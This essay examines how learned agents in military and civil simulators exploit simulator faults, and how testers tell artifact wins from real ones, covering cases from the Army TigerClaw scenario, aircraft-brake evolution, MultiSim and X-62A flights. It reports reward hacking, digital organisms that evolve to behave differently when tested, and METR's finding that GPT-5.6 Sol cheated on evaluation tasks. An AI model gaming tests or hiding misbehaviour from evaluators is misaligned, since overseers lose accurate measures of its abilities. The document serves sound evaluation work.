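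The agents fought a brigade-scale scenario called TigerClaw, which military experts wrote at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021), the blue force has Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, artillery, aircraft and drones, and must cross a wadi (a desert river valley), destroy the red force and seize an objective. Vehicles can cross the wadi at only a few points.

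The researchers built the scenario in two simulators, a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II and a military planning tool called OpSim. In StarCraft II, the agent earned 10 points each time a blue platoon crossed the wadi or a red platoon was destroyed, and lost 10 each time a blue platoon retreated or was destroyed. In OpSim, it earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and half a point for damaging one, with matching deductions for blue's losses. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal.

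In early experiments, an agent found a simulator fault that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues do not say which simulator had the fault or whether the terrain was the wadi, but either simulator's reward could have encouraged crossing it. In StarCraft II, a shortcut over the wadi would have earned the crossing bonus sooner and with less risk. In OpSim, being 10 kilometres closer to the goal for 100 steps would have saved 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10 points, as many as the agent could earn by destroying ten enemy units.

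Goecks and colleagues add that people often miss such exploits until they carefully inspect what the trained policy does. During training, engineers mainly watch the reward, which an exploit also raises. The researchers found it essential to have software that displayed the battles, and they wanted better tools for following each of the commander's decisions. They also noted that an agent that finds faults in a simulator can help engineers repair it.

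The laboratory also reported large gains over a commander that followed rules written by military experts. After training on 212,000 battles in OpSim, the learned commander fought 100 more with its policy frozen. Compared with the rule-based commander, it reduced blue's average losses from about 4 units per battle to about 0.4 and raised red's from 5.4 to 8.4. Narayanan and colleagues report blue losses of 0.5 after a somewhat shorter training run. The learned commander attacked with its tank and fighting-infantry companies and kept its vulnerable units out of the battle.

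Neither paper connects these gains to the terrain fault, and fighting with the strongest units is a sensible plan that could explain them. But casualty figures alone could not rule out an exploit in any experiment of this kind, and the 100 extra battles could not either, because they ran in the same simulator.

### An aircraft brake with a perfect score

A much older civil case shows how an exploit can produce a nearly perfect score. In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt, a Swedish software researcher, used a computer to evolve controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the story.

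*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes a controller that had to stop aircraft with a cable within 335 metres. The aircraft weighed 4 to 25 tonnes and arrived at up to 100 metres per second. The controller was not allowed to slow the pilot at more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or to overload the cable or the aircraft's hook. The search started with 1,000 small programs. It tried each one in a simulator and gave it penalty points for breaking the limits, so a perfect program would have scored zero. It then bred the next generation from the programs with the fewest points, with some random changes.

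Feldt expected good braking programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs had called for a braking force so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force puts no strain on the pilot, the cable or the aircraft, so the programs received excellent scores for braking that would have been disastrous on a real runway.

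Feldt's own account, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), is slightly different. He writes that the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. (The retelling also puts the system on an aircraft carrier, while his 1999 paper has it on a runway.) The two versions may describe the same fault. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large becomes "infinity", and subtracting one infinity from another gives not-a-number. Not-a-number never counts as exceeding a limit, so a simulator that checks only for broken limits would find none. Feldt does not spell out these steps. He also co-authored the 2018 collection, but his 2002 account is closer to the events. In both versions, the simulator mishandled an extreme value and rewarded it.

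The result was physically impossible. The most energetic aircraft in the requirements had 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy, and stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263,000 newtons. The fault was so obvious that Feldt became suspicious. If the simulator had only halved every force, the controllers might have looked well engineered.

Even though the fault was obvious, the researchers had to find its cause, and they looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm before they suspected the simulator. By then the exploit had spread through the whole population, and tracing a single simulated landing revealed it. They repaired the fault, checked the simulator for similar ones and started again. The results Feldt published in 1999, presumably from the repaired simulator, were much less impressive. A large majority of the 400 controllers had trouble keeping within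 the pilot's limit when the aircraft was light and fast, though they often exceeded it only slightly.

### When a good score is welcome

Feldt was suspicious because he had expected the problem to be hard. Another group in the same collection tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They scored each candidate structure by a standard criterion from geology and were delighted by the high scores. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

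In another project, physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search used it to look for stable structures. The search got an excellent score by putting every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search got another excellent score by violating a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration. They had presumably vetted the model only on the arrangements of atoms that physicists normally study.

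A system may also exploit the way testers arrange the test. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the researchers always alternated the two. Some networks evolved to ignore the objects and alternate between eating and not eating. If a test always alternated real vehicles and decoys, an armed drone could likewise score perfectly without learning to tell them apart.

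Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves), wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate in the main population began to rise again because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying whenever they appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used the faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by chance. This happened without any intent to deceive, because deleting the fast copiers that the test detected left only those it missed.

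If engineers penalise every exploit they notice in a military system, training will still favour the ones they miss. The next version will appear to have fewer exploits, but its score may be no more accurate.

### One model and three scores

Even when testers detect the exploits, they have to decide how to score them. A civil software evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on that decision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks of different lengths and reported a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

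METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
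|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in every row. A buyer who required a horizon of 50 hours would reject the model on the first estimate and accept it on the other two.

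As in the counter-drone example, none of the scoring rules replaces the missing evidence. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval in the second row is so wide. All three estimates also depend on detection, because any exploit METR missed was counted as a success under every rule.

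METR concluded from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that it could become more concerned if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.

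### When both sides exploit the same simulator

In a military test, red and blue may both be learning systems, and each may exploit a different error. Suppose the supply column's simulator also gives red an unrealistically powerful jammer. The table shows blue's win rate if engineers retrain both sides after each correction:

| Errors in the simulator | Blue's win rate |
|---|---|
| Marsh and jammer | 65% |
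| Marsh only | 85% |
| Jammer only | 30% |
| Neither | 50% |

The marsh adds 35 percentage points to blue's win rate and the jammer takes away 20. In general, if the errors act independently, the score is

s = p + b − r,

where p is blue's win rate in an accurate simulator, b is what blue gains from its exploits and r is what red gains from its own. Here that gives 50 + 35 − 20 = 65. The testers see only s. An accurate simulator and a column that really wins 65% of its battles would produce the same score.

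A result of 65% is unlikely to make anyone suspicious, because it is moderate and reviewers who watch the battles will see both sides win and lose. The two errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

Correcting only one error can make the estimate worse, even when the correction is justified. The column's builders have good reason to study its defeats, so they are likely to find the jammer fault first. Correcting it raises the win rate to 85%, which is 35 points too high, whereas the original score was 15 points too high.

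If the jammer error had been worth 35 points instead of 20, the score would have been exactly right, but only for that battlefield. In a desert with no marsh, the same simulator would underrate the column by 35 points, and against an enemy without a jammer it would overrate the column by 35. A test commander who had found that the first score matched reality might trust the simulator in both cases.

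The errors may also interact, in which case the formula fails. If the route across the marsh takes the column beyond the jammer's range, the jammer fault will not affect the score, and engineers who check that fault will conclude that it does not matter. Once they correct the marsh error, the column will return to the road and the jammer fault will lower its score by 20 points.

Letting both sides exploit the same simulator would be reasonable in a contest such as the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the aim is to rank the competitors. A test has to predict how one system will perform in war, so treating both sides equally is not enough.

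### Why training both sides together increases the risk

If the red force is scripted, only blue, the tested system, searches for simulation errors it can exploit. If testers freeze blue, only red does. When the two train together, both search, and one side's exploit can lead the other to find its own.

Suppose that against an accurate jammer, the column wins 50% of the time by road and 45% in its first clumsy attempts to cross the marsh. Training will discourage the marsh crossing before the column gets good at it. Against the overpowered jammer that red exploits, the column wins only 30% of the time by road and 35% in those first marsh attempts, so training will reinforce the marsh crossing, which is blue's exploit.

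Joint training can also keep scores ordinary even as the battles become unrealistic. If both sides improve at the same rate, each may keep winning about as often as before. In self-play between identical forces, the win rate stays near 50% by construction. Feldt noticed the fault in his simulation because the scores were nearly perfect, and joint training may remove that warning.

If the test uses the training simulator, every exploit that either side has learned will still work. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved 80 brake controllers under 16 different settings, hoping that they would fail in different ways and could cover for one another. But one simulator had judged them all, and he called it "a single point of failure". Similarly, if a tester trains many red and blue policies in one simulator, their agreement is weak evidence that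 the simulator is right, because all of them learned from it.

No public military study appears to have measured exploits by both sides in one simulator, but the Army Research Laboratory's work shows that the conditions for it already exist. OpSim allows either force to use a learned commander, and Goecks and colleagues report an average reward of 195 for blue's policy and −317 for red's, which suggests that both were learning. They do not report that either side exploited an error in those battles, but they chose to evaluate the version of the policy from the point in training where blue's average reward was highest. If red was learning at the same time, it may also have been playing badly at that point, which would have inflated blue's result even in a perfect simulator.

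## How testers separate artifact wins from real ones

Testers can look for the cause of a simulated win by watching the battle, running the same tactic in a different simulator, correcting a suspected simulator error and retraining the opponent, or trying the tactic with real equipment. All four methods work on wins by either the system under test or red. No public account appears to describe a military test that applied all four to a learned opponent. The best numbers on comparing simulators come from self-driving cars, and the evidence from live tests comes from American experiments with AI pilots.

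### Watching the replays

A trained red force may fight thousands of battles, but most of its wins will be variations on a few tactics. Testers therefore group the wins by features such as route and firing range, and have pilots, gunners or analysts watch a few from each group. The reviewers look for the moment the battle turned and ask whether the same thing could have happened outside the simulator.

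This catches errors that people can see, such as a drone disappearing from radar in open sky or the Army laboratory's armour crossing impassable ground. It is much less effective at catching information artifacts. If red's input includes the number of missiles blue has left, the replay shows red waiting out of range and attacking at the right moment, which looks like good judgement. Reviewers have a better chance if the display also lists what the policy received at each step. Engineers can then replace one input with plausible false values and rerun the battle. If red's win rate falls sharply when the missile count is wrong, red was relying on the count.

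Experts can also reject a tactic that would work. In Have Remy, a 2025 project, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to dodge missiles. Before the flights, Aerospace America reports, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to fly. Some of what the agents did in the air was still unfamiliar to a fighter pilot on the project. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats, and then dived. A reviewer who rejected every manoeuvre that pilots don't recognise would have rejected this one, even though a real F-16 flew it. The flight did not establish whether the manoeuvre would evade a real missile.

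The main cost is expert time, which rises quickly for rare tactics. If red uses a tactic in a share p of its battles, the chance that n randomly chosen replays all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Reviewers need to watch 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a tactic that appears in 1% of battles. If the battles last an hour, like those in the Dstl scenario, this would take about 30 hours at ten times normal speed. Sorting the battles first reduces the work, but only if the chosen features separate the rare tactic from the common ones.

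To avoid scrutinising one side's wins harder than the other's, testers can mix wins from both sides and stop each recording before the outcome.

### Running the tactic in another simulator

Testers run the same defence and tactic through many battles in two simulators and compare the win rates. If the simulators' code was written separately, they are unlikely to contain the same programming error. For example, if red beats the airfield defence by flying along a seam between map tiles, the raid should fail in a simulator that has no tiles.

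Moving a learned policy to another simulator is awkward because a neural network needs its inputs in the same form and at the same rate as in training. Testers can instead transfer the plan as a list of routes, timings and firing ranges, but then red can't react. When the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which simulator is wrong.

### The MultiSim experiment

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often failures in one driving simulator recur in others. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane using camera images. DAVE-2 uses a convolutional network, ViT uses a transformer, and TCP also receives the planned path. All three had driven 16 ordinary roads without failing in each of the three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey.

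In these tests, a search algorithm takes the place of a red force by designing roads that make the car leave its lane. Each road has five segments, each defined by an angle and a length, and the car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. The algorithm keeps 20 roads at a time, recombines and alters the most promising, and replaces some of the weak ones with random roads. It runs for six hours, or three and a half for TCP.

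In an ordinary search, the most promising roads are those on which the car strays furthest in one simulator. The new method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and scores it on four measures:

- how far the car strays in one simulator
- how far it strays in the other
- how close those two distances are
- how much the road differs from earlier ones.

The search therefore moves towards roads on which the car fails by a similar amount in both simulators. Sorokin and colleagues compared this search with single-simulator searches and with digital siblings, an earlier method that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then tests the roads from each search in the other simulator.

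To check the failures, the testers grouped them by the road's curvature and number of turns and picked three at random from each group. They ran each one five times in every simulator that the search had not used, and called a failure valid only if the car failed every time.

| Search method | Simulators used in the search | Reruns in unused simulators | Failures that proved valid, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
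| Single simulator | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| Digital siblings | 2, searched separately | 5 | 65% |
| MultiSim | 2, searched together | 5 | 70% |

More than half of the failures found with a single simulator did not recur in other simulators. But those failures also had to pass a stricter check, recurring in all ten reruns instead of all five. A failure that happens in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of recurring in all five reruns but only a 35% chance in all ten. Some of the gap between 47% and 70% may come from this difference. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer. MultiSim leads by only five percentage points there, though it sometimes found several times as many valid failures. Most of the improvement in the percentage seems to come simply from having a second simulator confirm the result.

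The averages hide large differences between systems and simulator pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey together, 99% of the failures found for DAVE-2 were valid, and 98% of those for ViT, but only 26% of those for TCP. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity raised TCP's figure to 80%, but DAVE-2's was only 55% with that pair, lower than with BeamNG alone. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that combining simulators with different vehicle physics is better for exposing control faults, and combining simulators with different graphics is better for exposing perception faults. If so, a tester needs some idea of a system's likely flaws before choosing the pair.

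Searching in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many valid failures for DAVE-2 as searching in the best pair of simulators, though it also found many invalid ones. Checking more than 6,000 failures took a little over 25 hours, whereas the searches took about 1,395 hours. A military tester with one good simulator and limited access to another could reasonably search in the first and use the second only to confirm failures.

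Sorokin and colleagues noticed some likely causes of disagreement between the simulators, though they did not trace them in the code. The car could not steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other simulators, which may explain many of the failures that occurred only there. In BeamNG, the car often drifted into the left lane near the end of a road, perhaps because of how the simulator drew the road's end. These look like simulator-specific failures, which appear in one simulator but not in others of equivalent capability.

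### What agreement leaves out

"Valid" in this experiment means that a failure recurred in other simulators. The experiment did not use a real car. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine with the same general type of physics, and all three simulators showed a sunny road across green grass. The checks would not have caught an error common to all three.

Military simulators may share much of their data, code and assumptions. If two of them take an enemy missile's range from the same intelligence estimate, they will agree about the range whether or not the estimate is right. Testers should therefore list what the simulators share before treating their agreement as evidence that a win is real.

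Requiring agreement can also discard real faults. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity, so the experiment's rule classed the failure as invalid. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and it placed them mostly between the roads the car could handle and those it could not. In these borderline cases, a small difference in physics can change the result. A red tactic that wins in one simulator and narrowly loses in another may have found a real but marginal weakness.

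### A fast simulator and a detailed one

Running every battle twice takes a long time, particularly if both simulators are slow. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tried to save time by pairing a fast, simplified driving simulator with a slow, detailed one. Their program predicts whether the two will give the same verdict on a scenario. It uses the fast simulator if it predicts agreement and the detailed one otherwise.

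The predictor's training data came from 592 scenarios, each run in both kinds of simulator. The scenarios covered two self-driving systems and three situations: a pedestrian crossing the road, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a busy highway. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on drives without a failure. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios. Simulators can therefore agree on most scenarios while rarely agreeing on failures, which matter most in a test.

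In the same amount of search time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs. Gathering the training data for one of the systems took another 7.4 hours. However, when the researchers took a sample of drives that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian drives and 16% of the highway drives failed. (The paper's text and a footnote imply opposite answers about whether the fast simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones.) Military testers who use a simpler simulator to check red's wins could likewise dismiss a real weakness if exploiting it depends on details that the simpler simulator leaves out.

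Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues treat the detailed simulator as the truth, so their method, SimFusion, cannot expose that simulator's errors. It might also steer the search towards them. If an error makes the car crash only in the detailed simulator, the simulators disagree, and the predictor learns to send such scenarios to the detailed simulator, where they count as confirmed failures. MultiSim would drop the same scenarios because its simulators disagree. SimFusion is therefore useful for saving computing once testers have other grounds to trust their best simulator.

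### Correcting the error and retraining the opponent

Once testers suspect a particular error, they can correct it, run the frozen replay described earlier, and retrain red against the same blue system. Reviewers inspect how the new opponents win. If those wins depend on another error, the engineers repeat these steps.

Retraining the opponents can uncover a real weakness that the exploit had hidden. Watching the old battles or repeating them in another simulator is unlikely to reveal it. Testers should train the new opponents from scratch, because an old policy that is trained further may keep behaviors that are useful only for the exploit.

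The computing can be manageable. If each run takes sixteen hours, as it did for the Dstl red force, producing five new opponents after each of four corrections would take 320 machine-hours, or under three days on five machines in parallel. More detailed simulators would take longer. Engineers also have to find and repair each fault, check that the repair has not broken anything else, and revalidate the affected parts.

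Experience with AI pilots suggests that retraining itself need not cause a long delay. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme retrained their AI daily and flew the updated software the next morning. Lockheed Martin says its engineers on Have Remy recreated behaviour seen in flight and tested updates within hours. In both cases the engineers were updating the agents that flew the aircraft, not a red force, and the Have Remy account comes from the developer itself.

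The method misses errors that nobody suspects. When testers suspect a value is wrong but don't know the right one, they can train red at several plausible values. Suppose intelligence analysts put a missile's range between 40 and 60 kilometres, and a retrained red force wins 20% of its battles at 40 kilometres and 55% at 60. If the requirement allows red to win no more than 30%, testers cannot tell whether blue meets it until somebody narrows the range estimate.

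Engineers can also randomly vary the simulator features they doubt during training, which makes exploits less rewarding. Suppose an exploit wins 90% of the time in one version of a simulator and never in nine others. Its average is 9%, so red does better with a real weakness that wins 60% of the time in every version. The Have Remy agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations for a related reason. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped real conditions would fall within the variations. Randomising protects only against errors in the features that engineers think to vary, because an exploit that relies on an error shared by all ten versions would still win 90% of the time.

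### From simulated to real dogfights

A live trial replaces part of the simulation with the real thing, and it can expose errors only in the parts it replaces. Successive projects using the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, replaced different parts, so their flights could expose different errors.

DARPA's ACE programme took AI agents from the AlphaDogfight Trials to real aircraft. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the plan in 2021 was to stage dogfights between small-scale aircraft and then have an AI-flown L-39 jet trainer face real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. DARPA skipped the small-scale stage and went straight to the X-62A. Programme manager Ryan Hefron said skipping it saved a year or more.

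The first flights took place in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four organisations flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not describe the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether any would have changed who won.

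In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) describes how the flights progressed gradually from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were aboard but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

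The flights were good evidence that the agents could control a real fighter safely in hard manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence about whether simulated win rates were right. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. A few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, had said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he gave no numbers and could have meant either flights or simulations.

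An important simulation artifact also remained in the X-62A flight tests. James Valpiani, a later DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. The flights therefore could not show how the agents would fight with incomplete data from a real radar. The flights also followed safe-training rules, so they did not test the very close head-on attacks that had worked in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

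Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over ACE's 21 test flights, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming of the agents. The flights therefore weren't 21 trials of one system. Frequent changes are a sensible way to develop software, but one version's success is only indirect evidence about later versions, so a formal test has to keep the version fixed.

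### A simulated missile and a real sensor

The Have Remy project, which Lockheed Martin revealed in February 2026, used the X-62A to check whether missile-evasion skills learned in simulation would carry over to real flight. Lockheed had trained dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators. At least five reached the final stage, about six flights in late 2025. On those flights, the students flew more than 100 test points, the planned sets of conditions that make up a flight test.

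Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* describes flights over California in which a real F-16 received a simulated warning of an incoming surface-to-air missile, and a computer then worked out whether the missile hit. The flights therefore tested the simulator's model of the F-16 but not its model of the missile. If the simulated missile turned too slowly, an agent that had learned to out-turn it in ground simulation would also out-turn it in flight, and the computer would record an escape.

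Lockheed Martin was judging its own product when it claimed that the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer." Two Air Force participants also told Aerospace America that the agents had made the transition successfully, which gives the claim some support from the customer, but they had helped run the project. Neither account gives figures comparing simulated and flown performance. The participants said that the escape rate was not the point, because some of the missiles were impossible to evade. In an earlier transfer test, announced in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), the company's AI flew an L-29 jet against a virtual adversary.

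In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT project replaced the simulated sensor and opponent with real ones. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet trainer, and the agent used the pod's data to intercept it. This removed one of the limits that *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* had identified a year earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* contrasts the project with earlier tests that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

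Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, reports 27 successful AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's Air Force article, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target but gives no number. If there were exactly 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 90%. That estimate would apply only to similar targets, and neither DefenseScoop nor Kohler describes the T-38 target as trying to escape or deceive the sensor.

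| Flights | The agent's information about the opponent | Opponent | Simulator errors the flights could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, December 2022 | Simulated and "perfect" | Simulated aircraft | Motion of the F-16 |
| ACE, September 2023 | "Perfect" | Crewed F-16 | Motion of both aircraft and some of the pilot's reactions |
| Have Remy, late 2025 | Simulated warning | Simulated missile | Motion of the F-16 |
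| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Live infrared sensor | Real T-38 | Motion of the F-16 and infrared sensing |

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme made its first autonomous flight in July 2026. Even when the aircraft use their own sensors, part of the fight will remain simulated, because "weapons flyout models" calculate where a missile would have gone.

Because live trials are so expensive, testers get more from checking a suspected simulator error than from measuring a win rate, which could take dozens of raids. If the simulated radar loses every drone that flies along the seam, flying five real drones along the same line may be enough to check it, without firing any guns. If the real radar tracks all five, the simulator is wrong about that route.

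### An order for the checks

Cost and the chance of learning something useful suggest this order:

1. Reviewers sort and watch wins by both red and blue.
2. Testers run the tactics that decided the result in a second simulator that shares as little as possible with the original.
3. Engineers correct the errors they have found and retrain the opponent, and the reviewers watch the new wins.
4. Testers use live trials on the tactics that survive, concentrating on assumptions that both simulators share.

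Watching comes early because it takes little effort and gives the engineers something specific to correct. The second simulator may reveal an error that nobody could see on the screen. Live trials normally come last because each correction can change red's tactics, and a flight that tests a tactic red has since abandoned is largely wasted. But if a simple measurement would answer the question, as with the five drones, testers should make it at once. They should then update the simulator with what they learn in the air, which may mean retraining again.

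### Why deleting the run gives the wrong answer

Testers who delete confirmed artifact wins and calculate the win rate from the remaining battles can underestimate the opponent. In the counter-drone example, this method gave red a win rate of 1%, because red had specialised in the exploit. After testers corrected the simulation and retrained red, its win rate was 60%.

When blue exploits the error, deleting the affected battles can also make the system under test look better than it is. If testers delete every battle that the supply column won by crossing the marsh, the few left show how the column performs when it happens to take the road, even though the same policy would still drive into the marsh in the field.

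Automatic filters have the same problem. MultiSim drops failures on which its simulators disagree, so engineers have fewer likely artifacts to investigate. The remaining failures can't be used to estimate how often the car would leave its lane on real roads, because an algorithm selected difficult roads and then kept only the failures on which the simulators agreed. A military tester could use a similar filter to decide which red tactics to examine first, but would still need to run new battles in a corrected simulator to estimate a win rate.

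The original run remains useful after the correction if testers keep both policies and a record of the simulator version. Engineers can replay it whenever they change the simulator, and if the old exploit wins again, they know the error has returned.

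## How limits on the opponent can exclude real threats

Checking red's wins after a test takes expert time, a second simulator and sometimes an aircraft, so testers would prefer an opponent that behaves realistically from the start. They can forbid certain actions, train the opponent to imitate human or doctrinal behaviour, or penalise improbable behaviour. Each method can reduce wins that depend on simulator flaws, but it can also stop red from using a tactic that would work in war.

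### Two opposite errors

When red wins in a strange way, a tester may mistake a simulation artifact for a threat, which leads to inflated estimates and pointless redesigns. The tester may also dismiss a possible tactic as an artifact, in which case the system reaches the troops with a real weakness.

The better choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the win is an artifact, A the cost of accepting an artifact as a threat, and D the cost of dismissing a tactic that works. Dismissing the win is the better bet only if

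q > D / (A + D).

If overlooking a real weakness does nine times as much harm as chasing a false one, the tester should be more than 90% sure that an apparent weakness is false before dismissing it. Nobody will know either harm exactly, but for a weapon about to enter service, overlooking a real weakness is probably much more harmful.

Limits imposed before training also make it harder to detect when a real threat has been wrongly dismissed. Testers can examine the replay when red wins through an artifact, but they have no replay of a tactic that a limit stopped red from ever trying, and the results look the same as if the tactic did not exist.

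### Forbidding actions

The strictest limit is action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would pick action a in situation s, the masked policy picks it with probability

m(s, a)·π(a|s) / Σ m(s, b)·π(b|s),

where m is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum runs over every action b. A forbidden action has a probability of zero however much reward it would bring. A penalty is weaker, because an agent that loses 5 points for leaving a road will still leave it to gain 6.

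In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) used masking in ReLeGSim, a simulator of ground combat between battalions. The researchers, who work for Airbus and the German armed forces, wanted to find weak points in a commander's plan, not to test an autonomous weapon. In the simulation, an attacker tries to capture an area that a defender must hold. The learning agent chooses a unit, then an action such as moving or requesting fire support, and then details such as a destination.

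Some masks remove orders that make no sense, such as requesting fire support when no target is in range. Others remove orders that would break the plan, such as leaving the route the commander drew. Möbius and colleagues first tried to enforce the plan with rewards for staying near the route. The reward code grew to more than 200 lines, but the agents still did not follow the plan reliably. They report that masking worked better but give no figures for the comparison.

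The masks that enforce the plan constrain the side carrying it out, which corresponds to blue in a test. (In one sentence of the paper's introduction, the opposing team strictly follows the plan, but in the description of the method, the masks apply to the agents that execute it.) Constraining that side is sensible because nobody can judge a plan that the units ignore, but this reason does not justify confining the enemy to a plan.

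Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that masking can prevent an agent from discovering a good strategy that briefly breaks a rule, such as leaving the route to avoid a threat. If testers masked red in this way, they would risk underestimating the enemy. Let R be all the tactics physically open to red, R′ the tactics that remain after masking, and w(r) the win rate of tactic r. Then

max over r in R′ of w(r) ≤ max over r in R of w(r).

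An unrestricted enemy could therefore do at least as well as a perfectly trained masked opponent, and perhaps better. In practice, though, a masked opponent may fight better than an unmasked one because it wastes less training on useless orders. That is a good reason to mask impossible orders, but not orders that are merely unusual.

### Imitating people or doctrine

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to predict what an expert or a script would do in each situation. Designers often follow it with reinforcement learning, so that the agent starts from sensible behaviour and then improves. In ReLeGSim, rule-based agents demonstrate established tactics to the learning agent. Möbius and colleagues wanted it to learn principles such as protecting the flanks and keeping a reserve, and found that the demonstrations helped most early in training. The agent that executes the plan also learns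 these lessons.

Lebanoff, Paul and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents*, applied the method to a red force under a US Army contract. Their agent moved among 100 stationary soldiers, half of them enemies. It gained 1 point for shooting an enemy and lost 4 for shooting a friend. A simple script supplied a million steps of example behaviour, and reinforcement learning then refined the copy. The researchers ran each method 50 times:

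| Method | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 29 | 256 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | −17 | 79 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 27 | 697 |

The last row shows figures for the most successful of three kinds of network. Its typical run was no better than the script, but its best run was far better, and learning from scratch usually failed.

The best agent also kept the script's habit of reloading whenever it began to move forward, even though this did not maximise reward. Lebanoff and colleagues consider this an advantage because the designers had asked for the behaviour, and it would be one in an exercise that prepares soldiers for a particular army. In a test, however, engineers might tune a defence to strike while red reloads, and the defence would then depend on a habit that a real enemy may not have.

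### Searching for the likeliest failure

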